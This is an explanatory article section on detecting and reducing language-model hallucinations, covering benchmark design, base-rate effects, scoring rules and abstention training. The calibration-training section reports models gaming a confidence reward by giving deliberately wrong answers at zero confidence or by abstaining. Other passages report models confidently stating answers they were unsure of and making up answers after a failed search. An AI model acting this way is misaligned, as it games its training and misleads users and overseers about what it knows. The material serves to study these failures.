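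Even careful annotators disagree to some extent. The documents in TRIVIA+ average about 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time. Their agreement was 0.46 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by collecting up to six labels for each sentence. In *Halluscoring 2026*, where annotators compared answers with verified answers and evidence, kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98. People label hallucinations much more consistently when they have a short, reliable reference than when they have to search a long document.

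### Planted errors and natural ones

Researchers can avoid most of this labeling by creating the errors on purpose. For HaluEval, a widely used benchmark, they had ChatGPT write false answers to questions with known correct answers. Belikova and Rykov call such errors synthetic. They call errors semi-natural when a model makes its own mistakes under conditions researchers set up to provoke them. For the PsiloQA benchmark, for example, researchers asked a model questions without giving it the text it needed to answer them.

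A model's natural errors tend to look like its correct answers because the same process produces both. Planted errors are written deliberately, which can leave traces in their length, tone or choice of words. A detector trained on planted errors can learn these traces and score very well without learning to recognize falsehoods. The labels can also be wrong, because a model asked to write a false answer sometimes writes a true one.

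Chen and colleagues compared detectors on planted and natural errors. They trained one detector, a Mistral 7B model, separately on examples from each benchmark. Another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged answers without any training examples. The table shows the share of hallucinated answers in the test data. The share for RAGTruth is calculated from the reported precision, recall and accuracy.

| Benchmark | Errors | Share hallucinated | Trained model: F1 | Trained model: AUROC | Judge: F1 | Judge: AUROC |
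|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Planted | 50% | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.825 | 0.815 |
| RAGTruth | Natural | about 18% | 0.671 | 0.871 | 0.617 | 0.825 |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 35% | 0.663 | 0.777 | 0.694 | 0.766 |

The trained model was almost perfect on HaluEval's planted errors and clearly worse on RAGTruth's natural ones, by both F1 and AUROC. The judge's F1 also fell sharply from HaluEval to RAGTruth, because RAGTruth has fewer false answers. Its AUROC rose slightly, which means it separated false answers from correct ones about equally well on both datasets. Planted errors therefore seem to have helped mainly the trained model, which could learn what they look like.

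TRIVIA+ is hard partly because of its long documents. The trained model's F1 score was 0.725 on documents with fewer than 1,000 characters, but 0.504 on those with more than 5,000. The judge's F1 score fell less, from 0.712 to 0.621.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found a more basic flaw in four of the six benchmarks they studied, including HaluEval. The prompts in these four contained both the correct answer and the false one. A simple comparison of the answers' wording, using no information about the model, had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.98 on these benchmarks, but was no better than guessing on the other two, where models answer freely. The comparison uses the reference answer, which a detector wouldn't have in practice. Its high scores show that the wording can give away the label, but they don't prove that any particular detector relied on this.

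In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detectors on RAGTruth, and all of them had an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57. Chen and colleagues' model reached 0.871, but they used only the question-answering part of RAGTruth and trained a language model to read the answers and documents. Most of the detectors in *PARALLAX* instead relied on activations or uncertainty, and the ones that needed training learned from only about 400 answers.

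*PARALLAX* also used a small test set of about 100 answers. At that size, an AUROC can easily be off by 0.1 by chance, so some of the detectors may be slightly better than guessing. Probes can also do better on natural errors. On HaluBench, the other benchmark with freely written answers, two probes reached an AUROC of about 0.91.

### When errors become rare

As the first section showed, a detector's flags are less trustworthy when errors are rarer. This base-rate effect also explains the judge's lower F1 on RAGTruth. If h is again the share of false answers, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

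share of flags that are right = h × (1 − m) / [h × (1 − m) + (1 − h) × f]

Suppose a detector flags 90% of false answers and passes 90% of correct ones, so m and f are both 0.1. The table shows its results on 1,000 answers. If it gives only a yes or no, its AUROC is 0.90 in every row.

| False answers | Caught | Correct answers flagged | Share of flags that are right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (30%) | 270 | 70 | 79% | 0.84 |
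| 30 (3%) | 27 | 97 | 22% | 0.35 |
| 10 (1%) | 9 | 99 | 8% | 0.15 |

When 30% of the answers are false, about 79% of the detector's flags are correct, but when only 3% are false, nearly four out of five flags are false alarms. For 79% of its flags to be correct in the second case, the detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 0.7%.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu prefer AUROC because it doesn't depend on how common errors are. That makes it useful for comparing detectors across benchmarks with different shares of false answers, but not for deciding whether to act on a flag.

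A common alternative to AUROC is PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. It is roughly the share of flags that are correct, averaged as the threshold drops to catch more errors. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends it when only a few tokens in each response are hallucinated. The two measures can differ widely. In *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), one detector had an AUROC of 0.900 but a PR-AUC of only 0.330 when looking for the token where a hallucination begins.

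That is still much better than guessing, which would give a PR-AUC of about 0.024, the share of tokens that begin a hallucination. On a benchmark where half the answers are false, guessing would give 0.5. PR-AUC therefore describes performance on a single dataset better than AUROC does, but it is harder to compare across datasets.

Benchmarks often contain a higher share of errors than ordinary use does. Half of HaluEval is false by design. For TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues chose questions on which a model's answer shared few words with the reference, because they expected more hallucinations there. The judge in their experiment caught 82% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged about 29% of the other answers, so 60% of its flags were right. If only 3% of answers were hallucinated and both rates stayed the same, about 8% of its flags would be right.

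The same thing happens to a detector in use when the model it checks improves. If the model's error rate falls from 30% to 3%, most of the detector's flags become false alarms even though the detector hasn't changed. This calculation assumes that the remaining errors are no harder to catch, but they may well be harder, since larger models repeat more of their errors consistently, as the section on uncertainty described.

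Rare errors also make it expensive to test a detector under realistic conditions. At an error rate of 3%, a test needs about 10,000 answers to include 300 false ones, and people have to check all 10,000 to find them. If they wrongly mark 1% of the correct answers as false, 97 correct answers will be labeled as hallucinations, about a quarter of all the answers with that label.

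## Why errors that are hard to detect are hard to reduce

A developer can try to reduce hallucinations by removing false statements from the training data, by penalizing false answers during training, or by blocking false answers before users see them. Each method requires a person or program to recognize the false statement first. For example, if a data filter accepts the false statement "The mother of Afonso II was Queen Urraca of Castile", the model trains on it, and if a grader accepts it, the model receives a reward for it.

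Developers can also teach a model to abstain when it is unsure, or give it documents to answer from. These methods depend less directly on detecting errors, but the difficulty of detection affects them too.

### Cleaning the training data

Zhang and colleagues argue that the amount of training data makes it hard to remove false statements from it. Earlier systems that turned tables into text used datasets small enough to correct by hand, and when people wrote or revised the training examples, the systems hallucinated much less. Llama 2, by comparison, trained on about 2 trillion tokens, or roughly 1.5 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 50,000 years to read that much text once. If every 20 words contained one factual claim, and each claim took two minutes to check, the same person would need about 1.25 million years to get through them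 all.

The survey is therefore right that people can't do it, but a program could read everything. At 10 cents per million tokens, a small language model could read 2 trillion tokens for $200,000. The harder problem is deciding what to remove. The developers of GPT-3 favored web text that resembled high-quality reference texts, and the developers of Llama 2 gave extra weight to factual sources such as Wikipedia. Rules like these select text by its style and origin, so a well-written falsehood from a respectable site gets through. Even a site's reputation can be a poor guide to accuracy, since bots wrote part of the Swedish Wikipedia.

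A filter that checked whether each statement in the training data was true would itself be a hallucination detector. Suppose 2% of 75 billion claims are false, and the filter misses 10% of the false claims and wrongly removes 10% of the true ones. It would remove 1.35 billion false claims and 7.35 billion true ones, and leave 150 million false claims in the data. Many of the true claims it removed would probably be obscure ones it couldn't confirm, which the model already has few chances to learn. The inequality by Kalai and colleagues shows that a model trained on perfectly clean data would still make errors.

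The example conversations that developers use after pretraining are much easier to check. One well-known set has only 1,000 examples, and another, Alpaca, has 52,000. Zhang and colleagues looked through some of Alpaca's machine-written answers and found many hallucinations.

Correct examples can also cause hallucinations. If an example correctly names Dulce of Barcelona but the model never learned this in pretraining, the example may teach it to answer such questions confidently whether or not it knows the answer. The survey cites evidence that learning new facts after pretraining makes a model more likely to hallucinate. To avoid this, an annotator would have to know what the model knows. Adding examples of "I don't know" has the same problem, because they show what the annotator, rather than the model, was unsure about.

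### What a detector can learn from examples

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a program can learn to detect hallucinations from examples. They imagine a list of possible worlds, each defined as the set of statements true in it. One of them, K, is the real world, but the detector doesn't know which. G is the set of statements the language model can produce, and the model hallucinates if G contains any statement outside K.

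The detector receives true statements one at a time, in any order, and every true statement appears eventually. It can also check whether a statement belongs to G or to any world on the list. After each example, it outputs a guess about whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are right.

The first theorem shows that such a detector exists exactly when a program could work out from the same examples which world is real. Dana Angluin determined in 1980 which collections of worlds allow this, and very few do.

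A simple case shows why true examples may not be enough. Suppose that on an endless list of statements, either all are true or exactly one is false, and that the model can produce every statement on the list. An opponent who chooses the order of the examples can defeat any detector:

1. Hold back one statement and show the others until the detector guesses that the model hallucinates. It must do so eventually, because if the missing statement never appeared, that statement would be the false one.
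2. Show the missing statement, hold back a different one, and repeat.

Every statement eventually appears, so all of them are true and the model never hallucinates. But the detector keeps guessing that it does. (The paper's own example, in which each world consists of the multiples of some number, doesn't work. The smallest number shown eventually identifies the world, so detection is possible there. The theorem doesn't depend on this example.)

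A detector that has been given thousands of true sentences about Portugal, but not the one about Urraca, has a similar problem, because that sentence may be false or just missing from the sample. It can do better when one fact rules out another. Once it learns that Dulce was Afonso's mother, it can reject the claim that Urraca was, since nobody has two birth mothers. Detection in this setting can be impossible only if everything true in one possible world is also true in another, along with something more. Invented additions fit that condition better than wrong names do. For example, nothing in a true description of Illingworth's poetry workshops rules out an extra finding about memory.

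In the second theorem, the detector receives every statement, true and false, each with a correct label. It only has to check whether the model can produce any statement labeled false. If the model hallucinates, the detector will eventually receive one of the model's false statements, labeled as false. This works for every countable collection of worlds, but the detector doesn't learn to recognize unlabeled errors.

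The theorems allow unlimited computing power and any number of examples. They leave out prompts, treat every statement as clearly true or false, and concern the model as a whole, so the detector doesn't have to identify which answers are wrong. Karbasi and colleagues argue that these simplifications strengthen the negative result, because real detection is messier. That seems right for most of them, though a real detector can also search for evidence, which the theorems don't allow.

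The simplifications make the positive result less useful in practice. If an expert mislabels a single true statement as false, the detector in the proof can permanently classify a model that never hallucinates as one that does. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labeled errors a detector needs and whether it can work when some labels are wrong.

Labels for plausible errors are slow to collect and unreliable. An annotator can reject nonsense in seconds but has to look up a plausible claim, such as one about Afonso's mother. If finding each error takes 40 minutes of checking, as in the earlier example, collecting 10,000 labeled errors would take more than three years of full-time work. Even trained annotators often made mistakes on the long documents in TRIVIA+.

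### Scores that reward guessing

A model can abstain without anyone checking whether its answer would be wrong. But most tests discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. OpenAI reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

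Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For a model whose answer has probability p of being right:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so at 60% confidence the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model should abstain. (The 2025 version of the paper gives the penalty for this target as 2, but its formula gives 3.) The table shows the expected score for answering at several levels of confidence.

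| Chance of being right | Right-or-wrong grading | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some school exams use them. Kalai and colleagues want to add a stated confidence target, meaning how confident a model should be before it answers, to the main tests that developers already compete on. One model can then do best at every target by adjusting when it answers. If the target is hidden, a cautious model does better under some penalties and a bold one under others.

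The penalties have to be chosen carefully. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by John Schulman, a researcher who worked on ChatGPT, that also rewards hesitant answers separately.

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, stated firmly | +1 |
| Correct, with hesitation | +0.5 |
| "I don't know" | 0 |
| Wrong, with hesitation | −2 |
| Wrong, stated firmly | −4 |

The survey presents this as a way to encourage models to express uncertainty, but hesitating is never the best choice. Each reward for a hesitant answer is exactly half the reward for a firm one, so a model that is more than 80% sure does best by answering firmly, and a model that is less sure does best by abstaining.

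These schemes still need someone to recognize wrong answers. Suppose the confidence target is 75%, but the grader accepts half of the false answers, about as many as readers did in the experiment by Palod and colleagues. A false answer then earns 1 point half the time and loses 3 points half the time, for an average loss of 1 point. The model would therefore score best by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure, rather than 75%.

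### Training models to abstain

Several teams have turned such scores into training rewards. TruthRL subtracts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a 50% confidence target, according to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026). Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty. The 2026 paper's method instead lets users set the target, and the paper reports that the method largely preserves the model's general abilities.

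A model can also learn to state its confidence as a number, p. The simplest reward is −(p − v)², where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model can exploit this reward by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence. This earns 0, the highest possible reward, while an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns −0.24 on average if the model honestly reports 60% confidence.

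*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found this kind of behavior in small Qwen and Gemma models. The experiments counted an abstention as a wrong answer, so a model could easily earn the reward by answering "I don't know" with low confidence. Under some reward schemes, models abstained more as their accuracy fell, and the paper concludes that this was mostly reward exploitation.

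*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a reward that avoids this problem by adding a point for correct answers. The average reward in the example is then 0.36 for the honest answer and 0 for the deliberately wrong one. This again requires a grader who knows which answers are correct.

Training for abstention works best when the model is less confident in its false answers than in its correct ones. *CalibraRL* (2026) tested this with a model that answers from retrieved documents. The model's accuracy generally rose with its confidence, but the two differed by about 32 percentage points on average, mostly because it was overconfident. It was more than 80% confident in many of its wrong answers, so a 75% confidence threshold wouldn't have stopped them. The model also declined some questions that it usually answered correctly on other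 attempts.

### The cost of withheld answers

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of the questions incorrectly in a multilingual test of factual knowledge, the lowest rate among the models compared. But it answered "Unsure" to 55.2%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the model's system card (the report a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks). It answered the other 33% or so correctly. About 27% of the answers it did give were wrong, so they were still unreliable even though it abstained on more than half the questions.

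Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than the earlier Mythos 5 on factual questions without reference material. It gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. A user who can easily check answers might still prefer Mythos 5.1, while a user who can't check them would probably prefer Mythos 5.

It can be hard to tell whether an abstention was necessary, because someone has to check the answer the model withheld. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a 2023 version of ChatGPT that described a film called *The Only Thing* as a drama, then said it knew of no such film when asked for the genre. They call the second reply overcautious because the model had already given the genre. But the model may have made up the first reply, a vague story about a woman named Emily and a town in crisis.

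### Answering from documents

Retrieval-augmented generation puts a reference into the prompt. If the prompt contains an accurate article about Afonso, the answer "Urraca" conflicts with the article as well as with the facts. Retrieval therefore turns a fact conflict into an input conflict, which a reader or program can find by comparing the answer with the article.

A model given a document may still answer from what it learned in training. Zhang and colleagues describe context-aware decoding, a method that compares each word's probability with and without the document and gives more weight to words that the document made more likely. Suppose that without the document, the model gives "Urraca" a probability of 0.5 and "Dulce", the correct name, 0.3. With the document, it gives each 0.4. One version of the method squares the probability with the document and divides the result by the probability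 without it. "Urraca" then scores 0.32 and "Dulce" 0.53, so the correct name becomes the more likely answer. If the document wrongly named Urraca, the same calculation would make the error more likely.

Legal research tools are a good test of retrieval because they search large, carefully maintained databases. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, counting an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, less often than GPT-4 did without a legal database.

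A lawyer has to read the cited case to find errors of the second kind, and a summary of the case may be wrong about a fine point of law. Zhang and colleagues cite this study as evidence that even legal experts struggle to spot hallucinations.

The tools in that study are now old, but newer models with web search still hallucinated about a third of their legal claims in HalluHard. That benchmark counts claims instead of answers, so it doesn't show whether legal tools have improved.

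Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when retrieval finds nothing useful. OpenAI tests a related situation by giving its models a broken search tool. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra made up an answer 23.0% of the time in tests through OpenAI's API, compared with 7.6% for its predecessor. A user who believes the model searched the web has more reason to trust such an answer than an ordinary guess.

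### Error rates of current models

The most widely reported error rates for new models come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis. Its main score, as launched in 2025, adds one point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, which matches a 50% confidence target. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on this test.

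The test also has a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and gives the share of these on which the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining. 极客公园 reports these rates for the models released in the fall of 2026:

| Model | Hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
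| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8% |

The share of a model's answers that are false can be much lower than its rate. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first, with a rate of 59%, answers 236 of the other 400 incorrectly and abstains on 164, so about 28% of its answers are wrong. The second, with a rate of 11%, answers 44 incorrectly and abstains on 356, so about 7% of its answers are wrong.

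The rate can also rise while errors become less common. A model that answers half of the questions correctly and has a rate of 50% is wrong on 25% of all questions. A successor that answers 60% correctly and has a rate of 59% is wrong on slightly under 24%. The increase from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra therefore shows that the newer model abstains on a smaller share of the questions it can't answer, but not that it makes more errors overall.

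Published figures don't always agree. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives a much lower rate for Carbon on the same test. Both figures could be right if their denominators differ. A model that answers 62% of questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 11% of the rest is wrong on 4.2% of all questions. The figures may also come from different settings or versions of the results.

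Developers' own tests can leave out the errors that are hard to detect. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers performance in cases that users flagged. These cases come from real use, but users can flag only the errors they notice. A model could improve on this test while making just as many of the errors that users miss. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford also told Fortune (2026) that the card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

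Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

### Whether fewer errors make detection less important

Models have become more accurate on many tests. According to *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post citing OpenAI's figures, the average hallucination rate fell from 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking to 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. A lower error rate is a good reason to check answers to low-stakes questions less often.

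When a model makes fewer errors, more of them can still go unnoticed if people check its answers less. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 answers are false and users catch 70% of them, so 30 go unnoticed. If a better model gives only 40 false answers but its users catch 20% of them, 32 go unnoticed. The experiments on readers suggest this is possible, because people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check an outside source.

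Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* makes the same argument. It quotes Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who compares the remaining errors to the underwater part of an iceberg. It also cites a March 2026 paper which found that service workers failed to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. People who know the technology well can miss errors too. One reporter who covered AI lost his job for publishing quotes that an AI had made up.

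The total number of errors can also rise because people use the models more. By June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier, according to Voss. Models improved over the same period, but the problem didn't disappear. Some of the increase may come from courts looking more carefully, so the figures don't measure how much more often lawyers file invented citations.

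How low an error rate needs to be also depends on how many claims have to be right. If 1% of a model's citations are false and the errors are independent, a legal brief with 20 citations has about an 18% chance of containing at least one false one, so a lawyer would still need to check all 20.
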